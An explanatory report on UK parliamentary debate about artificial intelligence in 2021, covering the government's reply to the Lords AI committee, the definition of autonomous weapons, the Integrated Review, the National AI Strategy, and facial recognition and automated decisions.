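# Artificial intelligence in the UK Parliament in 2021

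## The 2018 Lords report and the government's reply of February 2021

In February 2021, UK ministers replied to a House of Lords inquiry that had pressed them on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. The reply reopened an argument about what counts as an autonomous weapon, which continued through the rest of the year. Roughly, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Ministers also published a review of defence and foreign policy in March and a national AI strategy in September, and between March and November they resisted attempts to write duties on military AI into law.

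Parliament has two Houses, the Commons and the Lords. Voters elect the 650 members of the Commons, and a government needs the support of a majority of them to stay in office. The Lords is unelected. Most of its members, known as peers, are appointed for life, and many of them, the crossbenchers, belong to no party. The Lords can revise and delay bills, but the Commons nearly always makes the final decision.

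The ways of raising a subject in Parliament differ in what they can achieve. An oral question requires a minister to answer in the chamber and take short follow-ups. A written statement lets a minister put an announcement on the record without facing immediate questions. In a take-note debate, the Lords discuss a committee report or another subject at length and a minister replies at the end, but agreeing to the motion doesn't commit the government to anything. Of these, only an amendment, which is a proposed change to the wording of a bill, can alter the law.

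Peers table many amendments that they expect to withdraw. The Lords go through a bill in detail at Committee stage and again at Report stage, and by custom most votes wait for Report. An amendment at Committee stage mainly serves to make a minister explain the government's position in public. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, used the usual term, "probing amendment", on 11 March 2021, according to Hansard, the official edited record of both Houses. She was describing a proposal by Lord Dannatt, a former head of the Army, who withdrew it that afternoon and promised to force a vote at Report if the government did not satisfy him. Later in the same sitting, Baroness Goldie, the defence minister, turned down an amendment on military AI. She admitted that she could not answer many of the questions behind it and offered the peer who had tabled it a letter and a meeting, a typical response to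 a probing amendment.

### The 2018 report and the follow-up

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* on 16 April 2018. The committee wanted a code of conduct for everyone who develops or uses AI. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists the five principles it proposed: AI should serve the common good; it should be intelligible and fair; it should not erode people's data rights or privacy; all citizens should have the education to flourish alongside it; and nobody should give it autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

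The committee did not want a general AI law because it thought existing regulators were better placed to judge what their sectors needed. The UK Government agreed in its response of June 2018. It was less keen on the committee's requests for a national policy framework with a clearly responsible Cabinet minister, an annual progress report to Parliament, and a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to draw up a common ethical framework. Ministers mostly responded by pointing to bodies they were already setting up: the Office for AI, a coordinating unit inside government; the AI Council, a panel of outside experts; and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body. The Lords asked about the summit again in 2020, and the government mentioned London Tech Week in its answer.

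A Lords committee of this kind dissolves once it has reported, which normally leaves nobody to follow up its recommendations. In 2019 the Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords' other committees, proposed bringing back former members to take evidence on what had happened since. The AI inquiry was the first to be followed up this way, according to Wired-Gov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence*. The Liaison Committee sent ministers written questions in January 2020, heard witnesses, and published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December.

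Its main criticism was that ministers had created a respectable range of advisory bodies, but nobody at the top of government coordinated their work. Clement-Jones, in UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), called for a Cabinet committee whose first job would be to commission a five-year AI strategy. On ethics, the follow-up report treated the principles as settled and focused on how to put them into practice. It recommended that the government actively explain how AI uses people's data, since the pandemic had made the country more dependent on both AI and data. It also found that digital skills were generally too low (about 10 per cent of UK adults did not use the internet in 2018) and that regulators lacked training.

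### What ministers accepted, deflected and refused

UK Parliament's *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021) dates the ministers' reply to 22 February 2021, although the printed paper is dated 24 February. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers explicitly refused almost nothing, so their answers need some interpretation.

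Ministers came closest to accepting the follow-up report's recommendation on regulation. It had asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to prepare a training course for other regulators by July 2021. Ministers took up the aim but dropped the deadline, and gave the question to a subgroup of an existing working group of 32 regulators and other organisations. The subgroup would look for gaps and consider training needs, which ministers wrote "may result" in a course.

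The government implicitly declined to set up the Cabinet committee. It said that two departments shared responsibility for AI policy while a third body handled AI's use inside government, and it presented this division as a strength. It was "currently considering" a similar proposal from the AI Council for a strategy, which would cover governance, including at Cabinet committee level. This left the option of a strategy open, and ministers took it up that September with a ten-year plan. Wiggin, a law firm, read the reply as a refusal to commission a five-year strategy, while Clement-Jones, looking back in Hansard (2022), said the government had committed itself to publishing one. The text supports neither reading.

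The Lords wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to publish national ethical standards in two parts, for those who develop AI and for those who use it. Ministers deflected this by citing existing guidance and saying they were still considering the Centre's future functions. Their only new commitment was that the Government Digital Service would "explore" a way to make public bodies more open about their use of algorithms. This led to a transparency standard for algorithms in the public sector, which Clement-Jones cited in May 2022, though he saw no mechanism for enforcing it.

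The government responded similarly on skills and public trust. The follow-up report had recommended that the AI Council identify the industries most at risk from automation, and had called for a training scheme for people who would work alongside AI. Ministers quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 and create 133 million. They listed existing programmes, including 2,500 places on AI conversion courses, but did not ask the Council to do anything. They agreed that public trust was important and described research projects on data sharing, but these would not in themselves explain to the public how the state uses people's data.

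The Lords wanted ministers to appoint a Chief Data Officer immediately, to champion AI and the principled use of data across the public service. In the reply's clearest refusal, ministers instead named three people they had just appointed to run digital and data work. Parts of the reply also look hastily assembled. When asked to keep the country open to foreign researchers, ministers wrote that a new visa route "will open on 20 February". The reply was published two days after that date, and the route had already been open for a year.

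### Defining an autonomous weapon

On weapons, by contrast, ministers gave up a position they had defended twice. The House of Lords report *AI in the UK* reprinted the disputed wording from Ministry of Defence guidance on unmanned aircraft, dated September 2017. Under that guidance, an automated system follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It perceives its surroundings and chooses among possible courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a human may still be watching.

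Many other governments defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target without human intervention, regardless of what it understands. Alvin Wilby, of the defence company Thales, told the committee about the Israeli Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area and decides which target to attack. Armed forces had already used it in combat, and Wilby counted it as autonomous. It could hardly qualify under the British definition, which required a weapon to understand a commander's intent. No weapon of the time did, so the ministry could state that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and did not mean to develop any, and add that such systems might never exist. Because the definition was so narrow, this statement ruled out very little.

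Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, told the committee that the ministry's definition was so demanding that it made the term meaningless. The committee feared "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". There were also arguments for the British distinction. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, argued that a system instructed to identify targets by certain features is still running a predictable program, and she would not call it genuinely autonomous. Sharkey himself thought the Harpy was too simple for that label.

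The committee recommended that a panel of military and AI experts bring the UK definition into line with "that used by the rest of the world" within eight months. The weakness of this recommendation was that other countries did not share a single definition. Austria's included weapons that merely needed less human control than traditional arms. France's covered only weapons with no human supervision, and Italy's covered only systems entirely beyond human control, a threshold slightly lower than the UK's.

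Ministers used that disagreement to justify keeping the British definition. In June 2018 they said the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition", and noted that a group of government experts, meeting under a United Nations weapons convention, had yet to agree on one. Amanda Solloway (2020), the science minister, gave the same answer in a letter in August 2020: there was "no common standard against which to align", so the UK did not intend to change. There was indeed no common standard, but it does not follow that the UK should have kept its definition. A country can drop an outlying definition before others agree on a common one, and the committee had argued that the British wording was itself an obstacle to agreement.

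The follow-up report repeated the demand for alignment and said it must be the first priority of a new military AI centre, which the prime minister had announced in November 2020. This time ministers agreed that official definitions should not "undermine our arguments or diverge from our allies", and reported that the UK had accepted NATO's terminology. NATO defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", using acquired knowledge and a developing awareness of its situation, and following a course of action that may be unpredictable. This definition does not require a system to understand intent. Ministers repeated Solloway's sentence about the lack of a common standard but left out her refusal to change the UK's definition.

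They also attached a caveat. NATO's terms, they wrote, covered broad categories of autonomous systems and did not refer specifically to lethal autonomous weapons. For those the ministry had no "operative definition". A table at the end of the answer set the British blank beside four definitions from elsewhere:

| Source of the definition | What counts as an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No operative definition |
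| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by a human operator |
| France | It targets and fires with no human supervision and no link to the chain of command |
| Non-Aligned Movement | It can select and engage a target without direct human control or supervision |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | It can select and attack targets without human intervention |

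Clement-Jones welcomed the government's answer on 11 March 2021 as "a complete about-turn". He was right about the general word "autonomous", because ministers had dropped a definition they had twice declined to change, and NATO's was less demanding. But he overstated the change on weapons. Just after reading out the ministers' caveat, he referred to "the common NATO definition of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems), although NATO had not supplied one. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, had opened the same debate by telling peers that the realignment the committee wanted "has not happened".

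Browne was harsher on 25 May 2022. He said ministers had agreed with the principle, then spent a long time explaining how hard definitions are and promised to keep reviewing them. To him, this answer alone justified the word "complacency" in the follow-up report's title. His criticism is fair to the half of the answer about weapons, since the ministers' own table contained four working definitions, which made difficulty a weak excuse. It is less fair to the other half, where the ministry abandoned wording it had kept for more than three years. But the committee had asked about weapons, and there Browne's reading fits the text better. Ministers had dropped the definition that let them say Britain had no autonomous weapons, and had not adopted one that anybody could use to check that claim. Clement-Jones had come to largely agree by then, and told the 2022 debate that there was "still no comprehensive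 definition".

### The debate of 25 May 2022

That debate was the Lords' first on the follow-up report, seventeen months after its publication. They had debated the 2018 report in the main chamber seven months after it was published (Hansard, 2018). They debated the follow-up for an hour and three quarters in Grand Committee, which meets in a separate room and does not vote. By then the government's reply was fifteen months old and the national strategy was out, so speakers mostly reviewed what the government had done since.

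Clement-Jones found little recent progress on data trusts, arrangements under which an independent steward decides who may use a body of data. He was still waiting for the government's proposals on regulating AI. Lord Evans of Weardale, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, thought the state should use its buying power to push suppliers towards AI whose decisions people can explain. He said his committee's evidence suggested in 2020 that the state was not doing this.

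Browne said that since 1999 English courts had presumed a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and that this had helped the Post Office convict sub-postmasters with faulty accounts from its Horizon software. More than 900 people had faced prosecution. He argued that for machines that kill, the law needed either the opposite presumption or meaningful human control. The Bishop of Oxford called for a United Nations treaty to limit such weapons.

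Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the government, repeated that no international definition existed. He promised a defence AI strategy that summer, with an updated statement on lethal autonomous weapons, and a white paper on AI governance later in the year. The defence strategy appeared in June 2022 but did not settle the definition. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Browne still complained that peers had only NATO's definition of "autonomous" and had to guess the rest of the government's thinking. By then a second Lords committee had examined AI in weapons. Clement-Jones, a member of that committee, said in the same debate that it had shown that a working definition separating fully from partially autonomous systems was possible.

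## The Integrated Review in both Houses, March and April

On 19 November 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the Commons that he was raising defence spending by £24.1 billion over four years. He called this the first outcome of the Integrated Review, which covered security, defence, development and foreign policy and which his government had not yet finished. In half a sentence of the same statement, he first mentioned the military AI centre to which peers later wanted to give the problem of definitions.

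Johnson (2020), in *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review*, also promised another £1.5 billion for military research and a new RAF fighter system that would use AI and drones. To show what the money could buy, he described a soldier in hostile territory. Sensors on satellites or drones would detect a distant ambush and send a warning. AI would "devise the optimal response", and the soldier would receive a range of options, including an air strike, a drone swarm attack, or cyber weapons. Using AI to identify the best way to attack raises the question of human control, but Johnson did not say who would make the final choice.

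Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, called Johnson's defence announcement "a spending announcement without a strategy", according to Hansard's *Integrated Review* (2020). He was talking about defence as a whole and did not mention AI, but his criticism applies particularly well to the AI centre. Johnson announced the centre four months before the review set out a plan for a military AI strategy, and nineteen months before ministers published that strategy.

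### What the two papers promised

The government published the Integrated Review on 16 March 2021. The Ministry of Defence published the Defence Command Paper, its plan for reshaping the armed forces to match the review, on 22 March.

Ministers presented AI partly as a matter of science and technology policy. Lord Ahmad of Wimbledon, a Foreign Office minister, told peers that AI was one of the technologies "central to geopolitical competition and our future prosperity", and that Britain had to turn its advantage in science into mastery of them (Hansard, *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy*, 2021). He listed support for researchers and companies, work with standards bodies, and at least £800 million for a new agency to fund high-risk research not specific to AI.

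For the armed forces, the review planned a defence AI strategy and the new centre, which would speed up the use of AI. Army Technology's *What's in the Integrated Review for Defence* quotes the ambition as covering "the full spectrum of our capabilities and activities".

Ministers also hoped to influence international rules on AI. According to *Government refuses to rule out development of lethal autonomous weapons*, an article by UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, the review aimed to keep Britain at the forefront of debate on responsible AI and to work with other liberal democracies to "shape international legal, ethical & regulatory norms". The charity welcomed the aim but thought the government's response lacked urgency.

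In March, ministers told MPs that £6.6 billion would go to defence research and development over four years. Neither Johnson nor Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, said in his statement how much of it would be for AI.

### The Commons in March

In his statement on 16 March, Johnson referred to "emerging technologies that are transforming warfare" but did not use the words "artificial intelligence", and he left the details to Wallace. Hansard's *Integrated Review* (2021) records that forty MPs then questioned him. Fourteen raised the aid budget, which the government was cutting from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of national income. Eight raised Britain's nuclear weapons, because the review lifted the ceiling on the stockpile from 180 warheads to 260. Six raised China, five raised troop numbers or recruitment, and only one raised AI.

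Tom Tugendhat, the Conservative chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the review but said it had not clarified the strategies on AI and on financial threats. He asked the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to "put some meat on those bones". Johnson replied that the government covered every aspect of these subjects, "from artificial intelligence to the threat of cryptocurrencies", but he did not set out the strategies Tugendhat had asked for. Johnson brought up AI himself on one other occasion, when the Labour MP Meg Hillier asked what he would cut to make the defence budget add up. He gave AI as an example of the modernisation that earlier governments had failed to carry out.

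Other MPs asked about subjects close to artificial intelligence. Diana Johnson, a Labour MP, asked who would pay for the digital transformation of the intelligence agencies, and the prime minister talked about cyber skills in the armed forces. Darren Jones, also Labour, asked whether the coming online safety bill would contain enough power to deal with collective harms such as threats to democracy. The prime minister confirmed that it would, without elaborating.

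Wallace presented the Command Paper six days later. In his statement, recorded in Hansard's *Integrated Review* (2021), he mentioned AI once, saying that defence intelligence would use it to improve its analysis. He also announced work on swarms of combat drones, £2 billion for a future combat air system and further development of an uncrewed combat aircraft. He did not say what part humans would play in controlling any of them. The planned cut in the Army's trained personnel, from 76,500 to 72,500 by 2025, mattered most to MPs.

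John Healey, Labour's shadow defence secretary, also mentioned AI once. He welcomed the plans for AI, cyber, space and new fighter jets, but warned that such technologies might take years to arrive, which he said made this "a plan for cuts now with a promise of jam tomorrow". He asked about troop numbers, jets for the aircraft carriers, warheads and the ministry's finances, but not about how the forces would use AI. He also asked whether the paper's figure of £1.3 billion for single soldiers' accommodation was a cut or an error, since Wallace had said £1.5 billion.

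MPs had more immediate reasons to challenge ministers on aid and the army than on AI. The aid cuts were about to affect Yemen, and MPs had constituents in the regiments that Wallace was reorganising. The AI plans had no separate budget to attack, and Labour supported them, so ministers could commit the armed forces to AI without having to explain to the Commons what limits they would put on it.

### The Lords debate of 22 April

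Peers had more time, but backbenchers still got only four minutes each in a debate that covered all of foreign, defence and aid policy. Clement-Jones had put his name down to speak but withdrew before his turn. Baroness Smith of Newnham, the Liberal Democrat defence spokesperson, said the debate had lost ten speakers and that the pandemic's limits on seats in the chamber had affected several of them. She did not say whether Clement-Jones was one of those affected. Browne, who had led the argument over autonomous weapons in March, used his time to criticise the increase in warheads.

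Of the 50 peers who spoke, including the two ministers, nine mentioned AI. Several treated it as competing with soldiers for money. Lord Truscott said that AI and cyber were very important but "do not enable us to retake Port Stanley", the capital of the Falkland Islands. He calculated that an army of 72,500 could put at most 18,000 people into front-line fighting. Lord Tunnicliffe, for Labour, agreed that new technology would never entirely replace troops on the ground. Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Navy, accepted that AI was changing warfare but said that if a conflict came soon, Britain would have to fight with what it already had.

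Lord Howell of Guildford, a Conservative, took the opposite view, saying that in an age of drones and AI the Army needed fewer but more skilled people. Lord Boyce, another former head of the Navy, thought the review gave AI "due and proper attention". Ahmad had singled out AI and renewable energy among the sciences. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, of the Green Party, objected to this choice and endorsed only renewables. She said farmers and ecologists needed research on soils and living systems.

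Lord King of Bridgwater, a Conservative former defence secretary, argued that hacking, AI and deepfakes (convincing fake audio and video) made it more likely that one nuclear power would misread another in a crisis. He wanted reliable hotlines between their leaders. Baroness Goldie, the defence minister, replied that she was confident Britain's own nuclear communications were resilient. Her reply did not fully address King's concern about false or misunderstood messages between countries, which a resilient British system would not prevent by itself.

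In the review, ministers kept open the option of withdrawing Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, if "emerging technologies" came to pose a threat comparable to chemical or biological weapons. Browne and Lord Reid of Cardowan, both former Labour defence secretaries, asked what the phrase meant and whether it could include a cyber attack. Goldie defended the number of warheads but did not answer them on this.

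Only Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, asked about the rules for autonomous weapons. He based his speech on British military doctrine, which divides fighting power into a physical part (equipment), a conceptual part (ideas about how to use it) and a moral part (the ability to get people to fight, which depends on leadership and a just purpose). He thought the review was strong on equipment but too abstract about how its ideas would work in practice. As his first example, he asked what the "ethical, moral and legal framework" was for deploying autonomous weapons and using AI.

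Houghton's question about the framework was the most useful contribution on AI in the debate, because ministers could have answered it by publishing the rules they already applied or admitting that they were still writing them. Goldie replied to the whole debate for about 24 minutes without mentioning AI or taking up his question. She called his remarks on Britain's moral authority "profound and wise", and said the review reflected the country's wish to live up to its values.

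Shortage of time only partly excuses this, because Goldie was able to answer a question in the same debate about who controls a new weapon when the government had an answer ready. Lord Craig of Radley asked who was responsible for the National Cyber Force, the new unit for offensive cyber operations. Goldie told him that the defence and foreign secretaries were jointly accountable to Parliament for it and named the official who controlled the growth funding.

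### Clement-Jones's objections

After the debate, Clement-Jones argued in PoliticsHome's *Government must resolve AI ethical issues in the Integrated Review* that the government's position contained two contradictions.

The first was about ethics. In the review, ministers promised to support the ethical use of AI and to seek chances to work with other countries on its ethics and regulation. They also predicted "competition over the development of rules, norms and standards". Clement-Jones asked how these fitted together. An obvious way to reconcile them is for Britain to agree standards with other democracies and compete with China and Russia to get them adopted, and the passage UNA-UK quoted suggests this approach. But ministers had not said what standards they wanted. The European Commission had just proposed a law that would regulate AI according to the risk of each use. Britain wanted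 to shape international rules but had no comparable proposal of its own in March 2021, and Clement-Jones asked whether it would follow the Commission.

His second objection, on weapons, is harder to answer. Britain was a founding member of the AI Partnership for Defence, a group of countries set up to provide "values-based global leadership" on military AI, yet the Ministry of Defence still had no working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. He called this extraordinary, and it did weaken the government's claim to leadership, because a country can't easily lead others towards rules on such weapons without saying which weapons the rules would cover.

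Clement-Jones also renewed the Lords' request for a training scheme for people who would work alongside AI. He warned that systems such as GPT-3, a program that generates text, could easily spread disinformation, and asked how the online safety legislation would deal with this. The Commons had touched on the danger only through Jones's question. Clement-Jones hoped for answers in the defence AI strategy, which the government was then promising for May, and in the national AI strategy due that autumn.

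### The National Security and Investment Bill

Johnson twice pointed to the National Security and Investment Bill, which was already before the Lords, when MPs pressed him about China on 16 March. The bill let ministers examine takeovers and investments that might threaten national security, and block them or attach conditions. Telling the government about a deal was voluntary for most of the economy, but in certain sensitive sectors a buyer had to notify ministers and wait for approval.

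Ministers would set these sectors by regulation, not in the bill. In November 2020 they had proposed seventeen, including AI, reasoning that a hostile buyer could acquire technology with military or intelligence uses by buying the company that made it. Businesses complained that the draft definition of AI was too broad. On 2 March 2021 ministers narrowed it to three uses: identifying people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security.

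A week later, on 9 March, peers debated who should have to notify. Lord Leigh of Hurley, a Conservative, still considered the sector definitions "very widely drawn", according to Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021). He was speaking about all the sectors, and gave the example of a business touching on defence that someone starts with a good idea and £1,000, then funds with money from family and friends. Because the bill had no minimum size, he said, such investors could be caught and might walk away on learning they had to wait 30 days or more for a decision. Many AI companies start in a similar way, so the objection applied to them too, although the new definition had already excluded those working outside the three listed uses.

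Lord Vaizey of Didcot, also a Conservative, proposed instead to exempt investors from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States from compulsory notification, while ministers kept the power to examine any deal that worried them. He feared that the government had badly underestimated how many notifications it would receive. But he also gave figures that weakened his case. Of the twelve times ministers had intervened on national security grounds under the existing rules, four involved Chinese investors and eight involved investors from historic allies.

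Several peers opposed him, and Grand Committee can amend a bill only if nobody objects. Baroness Noakes, a Conservative, pointed out that a large British company might buy a small one to suppress a better and cheaper technology. Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, described a British company that had taken its technology to an American subsidiary, which made one small change to it. The US Department of Defense then classed the result as strategic American technology and blocked its sale back to Britain. Both examples apply well to AI, since its most valuable products are often easy to copy, alter and move abroad.

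The bill became law on 29 April 2021. The duty to notify took effect in January 2022, with AI among the seventeen sectors.

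## The National AI Strategy and Parliament's response, September to December

Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, announced the National AI Strategy to the Commons on 22 September 2021 in a written statement of about 300 words. Hansard's *Written Statements* (2021) prints it last of that day's five statements. Lord Parkinson, then arts minister, repeated the statement in the Lords on 11 October.

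Because Dorries made her statement in writing, she did not face immediate questions from members, as Boris Johnson had in March. Members could instead table a written question, wait for the department's next session of oral questions, or apply for a debate. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), 2021), her statement, listed three "pillars" and promised a plan to monitor progress. It did not mention the coming white paper on regulation, the defence strategy or the government's view of long-term risk, so members had to read the strategy itself to find most of what was worth questioning.

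### The pillars and the deadlines

DCMS's *National AI Strategy* (2021) started from the view that progress in AI depends on people, data, computing power and finance, and that countries compete hard for all of them. Under the investment pillar, ministers promised to train and attract researchers and to review how much computing power the country needed. They also wanted AI to benefit every sector and region, partly through the health service and government purchasing. Under the governance pillar, they aimed for "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world".

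Many of the commitments had deadlines, counted from publication:

| Deadline | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Three months | Publish the Defence AI Strategy and details of how the Ministry of Defence would adopt and use AI; consult on copyright and patents; publish a roadmap for services that check whether AI systems are trustworthy |
| Six months | Publish a white paper on regulating AI; finish research towards a transparency standard for government algorithms; pilot an AI Standards Hub; set up horizon scanning on AI safety |
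| Twelve months or more | Launch a national AI research programme; review semiconductor supply chains; work with security officials and researchers on catastrophic risks |

The white paper mattered most for Parliament because it reopened the 2018 agreement between the Lords AI committee and the government to leave AI to existing regulators. Ministers still saw good reasons for this approach, since the harms of AI are often old harms in a new form and a regulator that knows its sector can respond faster than Parliament can agree a general law. But they admitted that regulators might contradict each other or leave gaps in responsibility. They listed three options without choosing between them: removing some existing rules, continuing to leave AI to each sector's regulator, or adding principles or rules for AI that applied across all sectors.

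Ministers said the military AI strategy would come "soon" and would set out plans for the new Defence AI Centre. Alongside this, they gave the example of software the Ministry of Defence was testing to manage electricity, which might save it £50.9 million a year.

### "The longer term"

Under this heading ministers discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. They began by writing that what researchers had promised since the 1950s had repeatedly remained "about 20 years away". They added that AGI might seem like science fiction, but that concern about AI safety and systems not aligned with human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

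The government focused first on the economic and social effects of existing systems, but it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, to take the possibility of AGI seriously, and "to actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". Ministers thought full AGI would transform almost every part of life, but they expected many problems to arrive much sooner. They compared AI's likely effects to those of the combustion engine and the internet, and thought it could disrupt the world "long before any system 'wakes up'". In their view, present choices could decide whether AI would promote peace or war, and whether it would benefit democracies or authoritarian regimes. The state therefore had a responsibility to examine the threats it already faced from technology with civil and military uses, as well as the extreme risks of AGI.

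Near the end of the strategy, ministers said they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess such risks, starting with how much technical expertise the state had. Officials would monitor progress in AI more precisely, and central government would treat AI as a top-level security issue. In the opening summary, ministers also committed to finding out what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", but the later list mentioned only learning how to "anticipate and prevent" those risks, not advancing the technology. Ministers set no budget for this commitment in either place and did not say what developments would make the government act.

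This part of the strategy had little visible effect on the autumn's debates about civil uses of AI. Lord Browne mentioned AGI in the year's debates on military AI, but nobody did in the Commons debate on AI in October or in the Lords exchanges on facial recognition and automated decisions in November. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, for Labour, came closest when he said that AI was moving towards taking over functions that had relied on human intelligence, which he found "rather scary to contemplate". The Lords debated advanced AI and its risks on 24 July 2023, on a motion from the crossbencher Lord Ravensdale (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

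### Equality, jobs and skills

A written question tabled on 17 September, five days before the strategy was published, asked what definition of equality it would use and which equalities groups the government had consulted. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2021) includes the 27 September answer from Chris Philp, a junior minister in that department, who gave no definition and named no groups. He said that effects on equality would be "an important consideration" in later policy on regulation, and that the government would involve equalities groups then. He gave the same answer to a companion question about how the strategy would account for those effects.

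Philp's only concrete evidence concerned who works in AI. He cited the master's conversion courses that ministers had already mentioned in February, and up to 1,000 scholarships for them, many for under-represented groups. Under-representation was a real problem, as 53 per cent of firms in research for the Office for AI said that none of their AI employees were women. But the questions had been about equality in general, and a more diverse workforce does not by itself help people find out whether an algorithm has treated them unfairly.

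MPs debated AI on 20 October in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister replies but MPs cannot vote on the topic. Nick Fletcher, the Conservative MP for Don Valley in South Yorkshire, had asked for the debate. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Streetguide's copy of the official record, he welcomed the strategy but said it barely acknowledged the threat to jobs. He said more than 600,000 people worked in call centres, fast food and driving, and over 3 million in work such as warehouses, shops and the post. He expected AI to make most of those jobs redundant in the coming years, and thought young people would suffer most. He said "a reskilling scheme from the Department for Education, here and there" would not be enough, and suggested a new college in his constituency specialising in coding.

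George Freeman, the science minister, replied that people had also feared computers would cause mass redundancy, but that Britain had gained hundreds of thousands of jobs from them. He said the government wanted "redeployment rather than unemployment" for workers displaced by AI. He cited the master's courses, a promise of 2,000 more scholarships, doctoral training at Sheffield, and more than 300 apprenticeships at a manufacturing research centre there.

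Fletcher's estimate was rough, and he gave no evidence that AI would replace nearly everyone in those jobs. But Freeman's answer did not address the problem Fletcher had described, because a master's course is of little immediate use to a warehouse worker without a degree. The strategy's free Skills Bootcamps, which lasted up to 16 weeks and were open to anyone aged 19 or over, were more suitable, but ministers had not said how many displaced workers the bootcamps could retrain.

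Fletcher also asked what the government was doing towards a binding international agreement to stop AI from subverting democracy. Freeman named the international bodies where Britain was discussing ethics and possible regulation, but did not commit Britain to seeking a binding agreement. He noted that no Opposition members were present, although Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party had spoken briefly in favour of AI skills. The main Commons chamber did not hold a general debate on AI until 29 June 2023, according to Matt Warman, the Conservative MP who opened it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

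### Facial recognition

In October the *Financial Times* reported that nine schools in Ayrshire were using facial recognition to take payment for lunch. The software measures features such as the distance between a child's eyes and stores the result as a template. Lord Clement-Jones secured a short debate in the Lords on 4 November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Biometric Recognition Technologies in Schools* (2021). He said 27 schools in England already used such software and about 35 more were preparing to. North Ayrshire Council had paused its use of the software after the Information Commissioner's Office intervened.

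Clement-Jones wanted to keep the technology out of schools altogether. His Liberal Democrat colleague Lord Scriven agreed, citing Florida, which had banned schools from collecting pupils' biometric data in 2014. Scriven also pointed out that the Department for Education had told a campaigner in July that it held no information on which suppliers or types of biometric system schools used, and that its 2018 advice did not mention facial recognition. Baroness Falkner of Margravine, who chaired the Equality and Human Rights Commission but was speaking in a personal capacity, asked for clear legal remedies for people wronged by algorithms.

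Labour was less hostile. Watson thought each school's governing body should decide, and did not share Clement-Jones's fear of a surveillance state. He distinguished a system that checks one pupil who has agreed to it from live facial recognition, which scans a crowd for people on a watchlist.

Baroness Chisholm of Owlpen, for the government, also left the decision to schools, which needed parents' consent in most cases, had to respect a child's refusal and had to offer an alternative. She promised to update the department's advice "imminently", but said the department had no reason to collect data on what schools did and ministers had "no specific intention" of introducing general legislation. She conceded that a school offering an alternative might as well keep its old system.

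The peers' figures on police use can both be right, although they appeared to conflict. Lord Strasburger, who chaired the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said 93 per cent of the Metropolitan Police's matches were wrong. Chisholm said the chance of a false alert was at worst one in 1,000, and the chance of a true one was about 70 per cent if someone on the watchlist passed a camera. Her false-alert figure is the risk to each passer-by, while his figure indicates how far an officer should trust an alert. If 10,000 people passed a camera and one of them was on the watchlist, Chisholm's rates would produce about ten false alerts and a 0.7 chance of a true one, so about 93 per cent of alerts would be false.

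Chisholm gave an assurance that a human being always decides whether to act. Strasburger described how four plain-clothes officers acted on a false match during a London trial, held a 14-year-old black schoolboy against a wall and asked for his fingerprints. In a case brought by a councillor, Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal had already ruled against South Wales Police over their use of the technology because the force lacked adequate safeguards. The government still maintained that the existing legal framework was comprehensive. By December 2025 a later government had changed course. Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, told peers that it had opened a consultation and intended to create a new legal framework for police use of the technology (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

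### Automated decisions

Section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 let people ask for a fresh decision if an important one was based "solely" on automated processing. On 22 November, Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat, proposed extending this protection in criminal justice to decisions based "solely or significantly" on automation. She pointed out that the existing protection might not apply if an official clicked a button to approve a computer's recommendation. Her amendment to the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill would also have given people information about how the system worked, even if its supplier claimed commercial confidentiality.

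According to Parallel Parliament's *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill Debate* (2021), Hamwee quoted the home secretary's assurance that "decisions about people will always be made by people" and asked for a law that reflected it. She admitted that "significantly" was not an ideal word, and a court would have had to decide how much automation it covered. But the regulator's guidance already described the kind of reviewers she wanted, who weigh the evidence themselves and have the authority to reject the computer's advice.

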